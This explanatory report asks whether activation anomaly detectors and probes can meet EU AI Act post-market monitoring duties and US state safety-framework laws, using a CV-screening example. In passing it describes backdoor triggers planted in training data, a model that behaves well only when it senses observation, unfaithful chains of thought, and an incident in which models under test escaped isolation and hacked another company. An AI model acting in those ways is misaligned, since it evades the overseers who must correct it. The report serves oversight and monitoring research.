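# Activation-based anomaly detection and post-market monitoring duties for AI

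## What post-market monitoring and activation anomaly detectors are

Post-market monitoring is the collection and analysis of information about a product after it goes on sale, so that the maker can correct faults that earlier testing missed. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires it of companies that sell certain AI systems. An activation anomaly detector is a program that reads the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input, compares them with a record of normal operation, and raises an alarm when they differ too much. AI safety researchers adopted the idea mainly to catch models with hidden triggers or deceptive behaviour, rather than to comply with product law. Could such a detector count as the monitoring the law requires, and could it find faults that ordinary monitoring misses?

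### Where the duty comes from

Monitoring after sale began with medicines. Clinical trials enrol relatively few people, mostly without other illnesses, so some harms appear only when a drug reaches the general population. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* reports that in 1961 an Australian doctor, McBride, wrote to *The Lancet* about thalidomide after seeing malformations in up to 20% of babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy, compared with the usual 1.5%. The paper credits the thalidomide disaster with turning doctors' scattered reports of side effects into an organised and regulated system. In 1968 the World Health Organization started a programme for exchanging such reports between countries, which now has more than 150 members, according to *Adverse drug reaction reporting and monitoring*. Medical devices came under similar rules, and since 1984 the United States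 has required their manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions.

The AI Act continues this tradition. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, defines a post-market monitoring system as everything a provider does to collect and review experience from the use of its AI systems so that it can identify any need for corrective or preventive action. The European Commission's *Article 72*, which sets out the monitoring duty as amended up to July 2026, lets makers of some already regulated products add the AI part to their existing monitoring plan.

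Drug monitoring depends on somebody noticing a harm, as parents and doctors can with a birth defect. Harm from an AI system can be harder to notice. For example, when a screening program rejects a job applicant for a bad reason, the applicant usually learns only that they were rejected.

The duty falls on the provider, meaning the company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses the system under its own authority for professional purposes. How much the provider must do depends on the kind of AI. Article 72 applies to high-risk AI systems, which are those with a use that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment or credit scoring. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies build products on it. If its capabilities match or exceed those of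 the most advanced models, it may pose what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning a risk to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society that can spread at scale through those products. Article 55 sets separate obligations for providers of such models. Both kinds of duty can apply to a single product, such as a recruitment tool that runs on another company's general-purpose model.

### A CV-screening system that changes its cue

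Suppose a company sells a CV-screening system to ten employers. The company is the provider and the employers are deployers. The system uses a large language model, a neural network trained to process and produce text. The model receives a CV and instructions, and outputs yes or no on whether to interview the candidate. Each employer gets 1,000 CVs a month, and the system passes 200 of them. Recruiters re-read a sample of 100 and agree with the system on 90.

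One employer then copies a paragraph about company culture from its careers page into the instructions. The incoming CVs look the same as before, the system still passes 200 a month, and recruiters still agree nine times in ten. But in about 20 close cases a month, the deciding factor is now the college on the CV instead of work experience. The recruiters' agreement rate stays the same because a sample of 100 contains about two of these cases, and the candidates who benefit from the change are about as qualified as those who lose out.

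The numbers are invented. The mechanism is not. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models pairs of CVs that differed in the candidate's apparent race or gender, along with instructions not to discriminate. In a bare test setting the models showed little bias. When the researchers added a company's name, location and culture description, the gap in interview rates for one model, Mistral Small 24B, went from 2% to 11% in favour of Black candidates. They also tried CVs without demographic details, adding only a line about membership of a college's alumni network, and with Meta's company description in the prompt the models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges. (A college also signals prestige and region, as the researchers concede.)

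Asking the model for its reasons did not reveal that demographics affected its decisions. Karvonen and Marks selected 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

### Activations, layers and access

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers, each of which computes new lists from the previous ones, mixing in information from other tokens. The model derives its answer from the last layer's numbers. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. The weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine the arithmetic. They stay the same from one CV to the next, while the activations are new for every CV. If each list has 4,000 entries and a CV has 600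 tokens, a single layer produces 2.4 million activations.

A pattern across many of these numbers can represent "college" or "race", though no single number does. Karvonen and Marks averaged a model's activations over texts about one group and subtracted the average for another group. This gave them a direction, and the position of a new CV's activations along it indicates what the model has inferred about the candidate. When they moved every CV to the midpoint of the race and gender directions, the gaps in interview rates typically fell below 1% and always stayed below 2.5%. The correction also worked on the college-affiliation CVs, although the directions came from a separate set of texts that signalled race openly. The best reason to look inside the model in the CV case is therefore that its activations held information that its decisions depended on but that was missing from its written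 explanations.

Looking inside a model requires white-box access, a term that *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses for access to a system's inner workings, such as its weights, activations and gradients (measures of how a small internal change would alter the result). With black-box access, a person can only send queries and observe outputs. A CV-screening company that rents its model over the internet may have only black-box access. Karvonen and Marks measured bias in both commercial and openly available models, but applied their correction only to four openly available ones.

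### What three monitors would pick up

Ordinary monitoring of the CV system tracks inputs and outputs such as CV length, the mix of qualifications, the share of candidates passed, and agreement with recruiters. It would quickly show a collapse in the pass rate or a surge of applications in a new language, but in the example all of these measures stay flat.

If an employer or provider suspects a particular cue and can vary it, paired testing is probably better than activation-based detection and certainly simpler. It requires no access to activations. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) sent 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles, identical within each pair except for a name that suggested a Black or a white candidate. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in about 94% of pairs. In the rest, it passed only the white-named candidate 953 times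 and only the Black-named candidate 443 times, a gap of 2.12 percentage points that a chart of overall accuracy would not reveal.

It can only test cues that someone has already thought of, so pairs that differ only in names would not expose reliance on a college. The result also goes out of date. In OpenAI's models, the gap went from 2.12 points in favour of white-named candidates to 0.61 points in favour of Black-named ones in GPT-4o-mini, and then to no significant gap in GPT-5.4-mini. A paragraph about company culture can also change the outcome, so the tester has to use each employer's actual instructions.

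A probe is a small classifier that works on a model's activations, but it also needs a named target because it learns from labelled examples to recognise one category. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The team labelled prompts as attacks or harmless, recorded the model's activations at a layer near the middle, and fitted the classifier to tell the two groups apart. A score above a chosen threshold can then trigger a safeguard. Probes take very little additional compute because the model computes the activations anyway, and Google has deployed them in Gemini. They are also fragile, and those trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the team changed the probes' design.

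For the CV system, the provider could train a probe to detect when the model represents a certain type of college. But applicants also listed their colleges before the new paragraph, so the probe would probably fire about as often before the change as after it. Such a probe can detect that this information is present in the model, but not whether the decision depends on it. Karvonen and Marks could establish that only by altering the activations and observing the decisions change.

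An activation anomaly detector scores each new CV by how far the model's activations on it differ from a reference set that defines normal operation. The provider builds the reference set by recording activations from a period or a group of CVs that it has reason to trust. The detector doesn't need a named cue or examples of failure.

Many of these detectors are also meant to catch a familiar-looking output that the model has produced for an unfamiliar reason. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) named this problem mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates it with a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. The model may predict the same picture of the diamond whether the diamond will still be there or a thief will have tampered with the cameras. ARC wants to flag inputs that the model handles in an unusual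 way, even if the inputs themselves look ordinary, as the CVs do in the example. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) makes the same point about neural networks in general, that people can often check an output against the right answer but have no reliable way to tell whether a normal or an anomalous process produced it.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested anomaly detectors on models they had trained to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one set of names ("Alice" and similar) and to follow a faulty rule when it contained another ("Bob" and similar). The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, so a model can give the same answer to an Alice prompt and a Bob prompt for different reasons. The detectors learned only from easy Alice questions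 and then had to pick out the Bob cases among harder ones. No detector worked across all the models and tasks.

In the CV example, a detector might well raise an alarm after the employer's change, but it is less clear what the alarm would mean. The new paragraph alters the activations for every CV, whether or not the college affects the decision, so a detector could respond to the paragraph alone. Johnston and colleagues found a similar problem. When every normal prompt carried the same name, detectors could apparently score well by picking up the name, and on most tasks detection got worse or did not improve once the researchers varied the names. The provider could record a new reference set with the paragraph in place, which would reduce the alarms, but reliance on the college would then count as normal.

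A distance between activations is therefore only a stand-in for a difference in reasons. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly notes that tools for taking a network's computation apart can identify the features active on an input but not yet the mechanisms that act on them. Instead of using activations, Keenan and colleagues make many small changes to the model's weights and check whether its error on a new input rises and falls with its error on trusted inputs. In the CV case, Karvonen and Marks tested a correction for a known bias, and their results don't show whether a detector with no knowledge of that bias would have found it.

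### False-positive rate and AUROC

Researchers report two measures of how good a detector is. The first is the false-positive rate, the share of normal cases that set off the alarm. Suppose a detector scores seven CVs. The model handled five of them normally, and these score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. It handled two anomalously, and these score 5 and 7. If the provider sets the alarm to sound above 4.5, it sounds for both anomalous CVs and for the normal CV that scored 6, so the false-positive rate is one in five, or 20%. Raising the threshold to 6.5 lowers the rate to zero, but the detector then misses the anomalous CV that scored 5.

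AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates a detector's scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Two anomalous and five normal CVs make ten pairs. The anomalous CV with a score of 7 scores higher than all five normal ones, and the one with a score of 5 scores higher than four, so the AUROC is 9/10, or 0.9. A detector that scores at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. One of Johnston and colleagues' activation detectors averaged 0.84 with the model Mistral 7B and 0.76 with Llama 3.1 8B on the questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, which are closest to the CV case.

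A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms, because AUROC doesn't account for how rare anomalies are. The CV provider monitors 10,000 CVs a month across its ten employers, and the applicant's college changes the decision for 20 of those CVs. A detector that catches 16 of the 20 with a false-positive rate of 1% would also flag about 100 normal CVs. Roughly one alarm in seven would be genuine, and someone at the provider would have to work out which.

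## What EU law requires providers to monitor

In the CV-screening example, Article 72 applies to the company that sells the system, and Article 55 applies to the developer of the underlying language model if the model poses systemic risk. The developer can follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that it complies. Neither Article 72 nor the Code's measure on post-market monitoring mentions activations, so a detector can count as monitoring only if it produces the kind of information these rules require.

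### Article 72, clause by clause

In the consolidated text on the European Commission's website, Article 72(1) requires providers to establish and document a monitoring system that is proportionate to the nature of the AI technology and its risks. An activation-based detector can't satisfy this clause alone, because a monitoring system also needs procedures for correcting faults and people to review alarms. The proportionality requirement doesn't make a detector compulsory. A company that rents its model over the internet may have no access to the model's activations, and it would be hard to argue that the clause obliges it to change supplier. The case for requiring a detector is stronger when a company runs the model itself and screens 10,000 applicants a month, because the basis for the model's decisions can change while the pass rate stays flat.

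The second paragraph requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse relevant data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. A detector fits the words "actively and systematically" better than many ordinary tools because it scores every CV, whereas a complaints address depends on rejected applicants noticing a fault they usually can't see. The data may come from deployers or other sources, wording broad enough to include activations. If the provider hosts the model, it can record activations itself, but if each employer runs the model on its own servers, the provider needs the employer's cooperation.

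An anomaly score fits the word "performance" less well, because it measures how unusual the model's processing was, and a model can process a CV unusually and still reach a sensible decision. The score becomes data about performance only after someone checks what happened in the flagged cases, so a detector helps with this clause but doesn't satisfy it on its own.

Monitoring systems "throughout their lifetime" is a practical problem for a detector that relies on recorded activations. When the provider replaces the language model with a newer one, the old reference set becomes useless, because the activations of two different models are not comparable. The detector can't run until the provider has recorded a new set. Some systems also keep changing after release. *Chapter IX*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the monitoring rules, includes a recital (an explanatory paragraph before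 the articles) that describes post-market monitoring as key to dealing with systems that continue to "learn" once they are on the market. A fixed reference set suits those systems badly, because each round of learning alters the weights and so shifts the activations, even when nothing has gone wrong.

The same paragraph also requires monitoring to include, where relevant, an analysis of how the system interacts with other AI systems. For example, applicants may write their CVs with a chatbot. A detector might flag such CVs as unusual, but working out how the two systems affect each other takes paired tests and logs. The monitoring duty doesn't cover sensitive operational data of law-enforcement authorities. This exception presumably also covers activations that a model computes from a police file, so a provider with police customers can't count on access to them.

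The data must also allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still complies with Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. That section contains the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lists the risks that these requirements address: bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack, and a lack of transparency. A detector is much more useful for some of these risks than for others.

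- **Accuracy.** The provider needs to know the right answers, and activations don't supply them. A detector can only suggest which decisions to check.
- **Robustness.** A system is robust if it keeps working when its inputs or surroundings change. A detector can help here by flagging CVs unlike those in the reference set, although simple statistics on the CVs themselves might do the same job more cheaply.
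- **Cybersecurity.** Suppose an attacker has tampered with the model's training data so that a certain phrase makes it pass any CV. If only five applicants a month use the phrase, the pass rate hardly moves. AI safety researchers took up anomaly detection partly to catch hidden triggers of this kind, so the link to the legal requirement is closest here.
- **Bias.** The Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to establish practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that could lead to discrimination. A detector can point to candidates whom the model may have judged for a different reason than usual, but it can't establish the reason.

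Other requirements in Section 2, such as keeping technical documentation, have nothing to do with activations.

The invented CV figures show how a detector might help with the bias requirement. The detector flags about 116 CVs a month, 16 correctly and about 100 falsely. A random monthly sample of the same size would contain an affected CV about once every four months. The provider would have to run a paired test on each flagged CV, changing only the college. Re-reading the CVs wouldn't be enough, because the candidates who benefit are about as qualified as those who lose out. The detector would select the CVs to test, and the test results would be the evidence about compliance.

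Checks like this may involve sensitive personal data, since a model's activations on a CV can reveal what it has inferred about the applicant's race. The Omnibus added Article 4a to the Act, which allows providers, exceptionally and where strictly necessary, to process such data to detect and correct bias. A provider that decodes race from activations would probably need to rely on this article. The article only gives permission. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) cites a sentence in the article under which it creates no obligation to look for bias, although that sentence concerns the newly added systems and models outside the high-risk category.

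### The monitoring plan

Article 72(3) requires the provider to base its monitoring system on a written plan, which forms part of the AI system's technical documentation. The provider needs this plan whether or not it monitors activations. A detector would gain legal significance if the plan included it, because an authority could then check whether the provider scores activations and reviews the alarms as promised. Under the amended Act, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can obtain this documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that supervises products on sale.

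The original Act required the Commission to lay down a binding template for the plan by February 2026. The Omnibus removed that power and instead requires the Commission to issue guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. A recital of the Omnibus describes the template as voluntary and says that providers should be free to tailor their monitoring to their own organisation. The fourth paragraph, on products that already have a monitoring plan under other laws, still refers to providers "using the template", wording left over from the original scheme.

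The change has mixed effects on activation monitoring. A binding template listing required data could have made internal signals standard across the EU, or it could have left them out and given providers a reason never to consider them. Under the new arrangement, each provider of a high-risk system decides what to collect and must be able to defend that choice. If the Commission's template listed activations as a possible data source, it would make them a normal part of monitoring without requiring anyone to record them.

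### When the duty starts

The Omnibus postponed most requirements for high-risk systems, but it is unclear whether it also postponed the monitoring duty. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026. The exception for high-risk systems covers only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that the laws in Annex I already regulate. The duties to monitor systems (Article 72) and report serious incidents (Article 73) are in Chapter IX, which the exception doesn't mention. Read literally, the Act has required both since 2 August 2026.

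Some trackers read it that way. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* records both articles as applicable from 2 August 2026 to AI in regulated products, and even describes the Omnibus as bringing the monitoring duty forward. Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives the same date for incident reporting. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) also gives August 2026 as the start date for the reporting rules, but it was published in September 2025, before the amendment.

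The duty probably has almost no effect yet. Article 72 covers high-risk systems, but Chapter III, Section 1, which determines which systems are high-risk, doesn't apply yet. Providers have to monitor compliance with Section 2, which doesn't apply yet either. For high-risk systems already on the market when Chapter III starts to apply, the Act binds providers and deployers only if the system's design changes significantly from that date (Article 111(2)). A CV-screening system that goes on sale in October 2026 is therefore outside the Act until at least 2 December 2027.

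The legislators seem to have understood the dates the same way. The Omnibus requires separate rules for machinery that must reflect Articles 72 and 73 along with the other high-risk requirements. It sets 2 August 2028 as the date for all of them, to match the start of the high-risk rules. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due three months before the rules for recruitment systems begin, which would be odd if the monitoring duty had already applied for a year.

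| Date | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Obligations for general-purpose AI models, including Article 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | General application of the Act, including Articles 72 and 73 by the letter; enforcement against providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | Compliance for general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance and template for the monitoring plan |
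| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for listed uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, even if their design has not changed |

Under Article 111(2), a private company's CV system that is on sale before 2 December 2027 can stay outside the monitoring duty even after that date, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. An employer who pastes a paragraph about company culture into the instructions has probably not changed the design, so the shift towards judging candidates by their college could happen in a system that nobody has a duty to monitor under Article 72. Replacing the language model would more likely count as a significant change, so companies that upgrade their models often may soon lose the exemption.

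### Article 55 and Measure 3.5 of the Code

Article 55 of the AI Act, which already applies, requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to request documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

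The practical detail is in the Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that deals with systemic risk. Companies sign the Code voluntarily and can comply with Article 55 in other ways. The experts who led the drafting assumed the rules would bind only about 5 to 15 companies. They also warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, the threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk.

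The Code applies to models, not AI systems, so the seller of the CV tool has no duties under it. The seller also cannot expect the model's developer to find the fault in the tool, because an undue preference for certain colleges at one employer is far too small to be a systemic risk. That preference falls under discrimination law and Article 72.

Measure 3.5 commits signatories to "appropriate post-market monitoring". They must gather information that helps determine whether a systemic risk may have become unacceptable and whether they need to update the Model Report, which explains to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable. The information must concern the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". In ordinary terms, capabilities are what the model can do, propensities are how it tends to behave, affordances are the tools and access it has, and effects are the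 consequences of its use.

An activation detector helps least with monitoring affordances and effects, because the company knows from its own settings which tools it has connected to the model, and the effects occur outside the model. A detector might help with capabilities by picking out an unusual task that someone should examine, but only a test can show whether the model can complete it. Detectors are best suited to monitoring propensities, because a model's tendency to behave differently under some conditions could show up in its activations before it causes an incident, or when the outputs look the same.

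Signatories must also "take into account" a list of eleven example methods, which obliges them to consider the methods but not to use each one. Seven of the examples draw on people or material outside the company:

- feedback from users
- anonymous reporting channels
- incident forms
- rewards for people who find flaws
- community evaluations and public leaderboards
- talks with affected groups
- searches of forums, social media, software repositories and known malware for patterns of use

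The eighth is supporting scientific study of the model, which could include research on its activations. The ninth is logging and analysing the model's inputs and outputs while protecting privacy, and the tenth is collecting information about breaches of the model's usage rules.

The eleventh method, monitoring aspects of models that are relevant to systemic risk and "not transparent to third parties", comes closest to covering activations. The example given is hidden chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers but that some companies don't show to users. The activations of a closed model fit the wording well, since nobody outside the company can see them. But a person can recognise a plan to deceive by reading a chain of thought, and would need a tool to interpret a list of 4,000 activation values. A signatory that wants to rely on the eleventh method would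 have to show that its detector's scores provide information about systemic risk.

The method also doesn't fit models whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can compute such a model's activations themselves, so the activations are arguably already transparent to third parties. The developer has activations from real use only where it runs the model itself, mainly in its own products. The measure specifically requires signatories that offer products built on their own model to monitor the model within those products.

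If a company uses a detector's alarm to block or delay an answer, the detector is also a safety mitigation, and Measure 5.1 applies. That measure lists monitoring and filtering of inputs and outputs, and allows for "other emerging safety mitigations", such as defenses against a model that can subvert its other safeguards. An activation detector could qualify as one of these mitigations. The Gemini probes already work similarly, although they look for a known category.

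Measure 5.1 requires a mitigation to be sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, for instance when users try to trick the model into ignoring its restrictions, but Measure 3.5 has no such condition. If a determined attacker can evade a detector, a signatory could therefore still use it as one source of information among several under Measure 3.5, but would have trouble justifying it as a safeguard under Measure 5.1.

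### Are outcomes enough?

Whether Measure 3.5 requires internal evidence depends on the purpose of the monitoring. On one reading, only outcomes matter. Signatories monitor to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and under Measure 4.1 they make that judgement using risk levels defined by the model's capabilities, which can be tested from the outside. Including propensities in the definition is optional. The "and/or" in the list of information lets a signatory concentrate on some of the four items, and another recital of the Code recognises alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. On that reading, a company that learns enough from incidents, logs and tests would not need activations.

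The other reading starts from the risks. According to the Commission, providers of the most advanced models must address loss of control, along with chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. A model that behaved well only when it detected signs of being observed could produce a flawless record of outputs until its first serious failure. Records of outcomes are weakest in this case, because monitoring is meant to allow action before that failure.

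Measure 5.1 also gives "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces", written reasoning that doesn't reflect what actually led to the answer, as an example of an undesirable propensity. The Code's own example of looking inside a model is reading its hidden chain of thought, which can mislead the reader if the model has this propensity. Karvonen and Marks found a similar defect in the explanations they collected, but they did so by varying the CVs and comparing the answers, without looking at activations. Internal evidence is relevant to this propensity, but careful external tests can sometimes find it too.

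On the text alone, the reading based on outcomes is stronger. A signatory doesn't breach Measure 3.5 merely by not recording activations. But whether its monitoring is appropriate also depends on what it has claimed about its model. Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to include a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If a company argues that its model is safe because it can't carry out a long cyberattack, it can use tests and usage logs to detect when that stops being true. If it argues instead that the model could carry out such an attack but has no tendency to, its monitoring has to be able to detect a change in tendency. Monitoring only outputs would be hard to call appropriate if the foreseeable failure wouldn't be visible in them.

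### Could "state of the art" make detectors an expected method?

The Code sets a lower standard for monitoring than for the steps around it. Measures 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 require "at least state-of-the-art" methods for evaluating models, modelling risks and estimating them. Measure 3.5 requires monitoring to be appropriate, and uses the stricter phrase only for techniques that trace inputs and outputs, such as watermarks. The drafters probably meant to give providers more freedom in monitoring, since they used the phrase in three neighbouring measures.

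The first recital of the Code narrows the difference. Signatories recognise that taking appropriate measures will "often require" at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. Few companies could claim that reading outputs conclusively rules out loss of control. The recital guides how the Code is interpreted but doesn't itself create a duty, and "often" allows exceptions. Still, a signatory that ignored a clearly better method would need to explain why.

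Signatories could have to give that explanation every year, because they must reassess their Safety and Security Framework at least every 12 months after a model's release. The Framework describes how they manage systemic risk, and they commit to keeping it at least state of the art. It also covers monitoring, so a method that several companies had adopted with good results would be difficult to leave out of the assessment. The AI Office could speed this up, because signatories agree to interpret the Code in line with the Office's guidance. The experts who led the drafting also recommended updating the Code regularly, for example every two years. An optional method could therefore become expected without any change to the AI Act.

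Activation anomaly detectors are some way from that point. Johnston and colleagues reported uneven results, so a company could fairly argue that the method is new but not state of the art. Probes are further along. Google already uses them in a product, so the AI Office could more easily expect signatories to have probes for known kinds of misuse than detectors for unknown faults.

Regulators might borrow a test of adequacy from the Omnibus, which bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. A recital explains that safeguards are adequate if they align with state-of-the-art measures and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently less likely. Legislators wrote this test for a different rule, which concerns prevention rather than monitoring. Applied to activation detectors, it would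 require a provider to demonstrate that the detector catches the faults it is meant to catch in the provider's own system.

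## What company safety frameworks and US state laws add

California and New York require the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. Neither state requires activation monitoring, but a developer that promises it in its framework could face a penalty for not doing it. The wording of a framework therefore matters more than it did when frameworks were voluntary.

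### How a voluntary framework becomes binding

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out which severe risks it looks for in its models and how it will respond to them. Anthropic, which develops Claude, published its first in September 2023, when no law required one.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Anthropic, which endorsed the Act, lists publishing a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks among the law's key requirements. This requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They must also follow what they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if they don't. The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements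 about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and works in much the same way. Large developers must publish a framework, and the state can enforce it with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Both laws address catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage, and do not apply to the company selling the CV-screening tool. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but unlike Article 72, it does not require collecting performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Developers choose their own methods, and Anthropic praised the law for preserving that flexibility.

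Under the EU Code, the AI Office has to judge whether a company's monitoring is appropriate, which requires a view on what activation detectors can do. If a company's published safety framework is specific enough to be violated, a case under SB 53 is much easier to bring, because the attorney general can compare the company's conduct with that framework.

### What the companies have promised

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI (2026) describes its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

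The legal document lists "post-launch monitoring tools (classifiers, automated detection, human review, and investigations)" among the ways OpenAI decides whether a model needs more safeguards. For harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The document mentions chains of thought only when describing how dangerous a model might become, and it doesn't mention activations, probes or interpretability. A probe is a kind of classifier, so OpenAI could use probes under this wording, but it could also stop using them without breaking a commitment.

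In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from that month, objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The Future of Life Institute (2025) also found that the framework gave only illustrative examples of safeguards. OpenAI has been rewriting the document since August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In the July breach, OpenAI models under test escaped an isolated environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

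Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) is more specific about misuse than about models that act against their developer's wishes. To stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it introduced for this purpose. For misaligned models in high-stakes settings, it promises to describe its monitoring practices in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The latest *Risk Report* (August 2026) has an appendix on monitoring the company's internal use of its models that covers automated checks after the fact and classifiers that block actions.

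Anthropic's policy refers once to looking inside a model. When AI can automate AI research, Anthropic plans to conduct alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability", the attempt to work out how a network computes its answers. These assessments examine a model's behavioural patterns and tendencies rather than monitoring the model as it handles customers' requests, and the policy doesn't mention activations or probes.

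The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework name automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as a possible defence against a model that might undermine human control. The company expected to need other methods once models could reason in ways people can't follow. Its Gemini probes show that a company may monitor activations in a product even if no state law requires it.

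### What a specific promise would cost

Suppose two developers each handle a million tool-use requests a day. The first writes in its framework that it uses "automated detection and human review". The second writes that it scores the activations on every request against a reference set and that a person reviews every alarm within 24 hours. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the second developer gets about 1,000 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes about 21 people working eight-hour shifts.

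The second developer then releases a new model, and its detector is off for a week while engineers record a new reference set. When the detector comes back on, customers are using the model for unfamiliar tasks. Alarms double, and half wait more than a day for review. The second developer has now broken its framework twice. The first developer, which has no activation detector and reads 50 conversations a day, has complied throughout.

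A developer in this position can amend its framework, but SB 53 requires it to publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, so it would have to announce that it was weakening its monitoring. A lawyer reviewing the draft framework would probably advise leaving out the detector, or at least the 24-hour commitment. The maximum penalty is small for companies of this size, so the publicity and the risk of a lawsuit may matter more than the fine.

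The existing documents fit this incentive. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Zvi Mowshowitz's October 2026 blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, who argues, among other criticisms, that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. OpenAI is a clearer example. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published in October 2026, describes an internal monitoring system whose first layer is "activation probes". The other layers are an AI reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and human responders. The legal framework OpenAI published five months earlier did not mention probes.

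Fear of liability is only one possible explanation. OpenAI may not have been ready to commit to the probes in May, and methods in this field change quickly. Anthropic gives a similar reason in its policy, saying that listing the controls needed for future models proved "overly rigid". It now prefers to specify what a developer must be able to argue about the risk. A list written in 2024 might well have committed companies to monitors that they would now be right to replace.

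When Anthropic describes a safeguard in one of its Risk Reports, it commits either to keep to the description or to track and report noteworthy changes. Under such a rule, a developer could describe an activation detector in detail, including its false-positive rate, and later report that it was off for a week. This suits an experimental monitor better than a fixed promise, because the developer can be specific without having to keep the detector unchanged. But the rule is Anthropic's own, in a voluntary policy, and outsiders have less to enforce when the company can comply by reporting a change.

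Developers can also benefit from making specific promises. Anthropic argues that public goals act as a "forcing function" for safety work that would otherwise lose out to commercial priorities. This argument is about discipline inside the company, and Anthropic doesn't claim that regulators will be more lenient with developers that make commitments. Anthropic also limits its exposure by stating that the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap are not hard commitments, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out. A rule that gave developers credit for specific monitoring promises, for instance by excusing short outages that they report promptly, would change the incentives for the second developer in the example.

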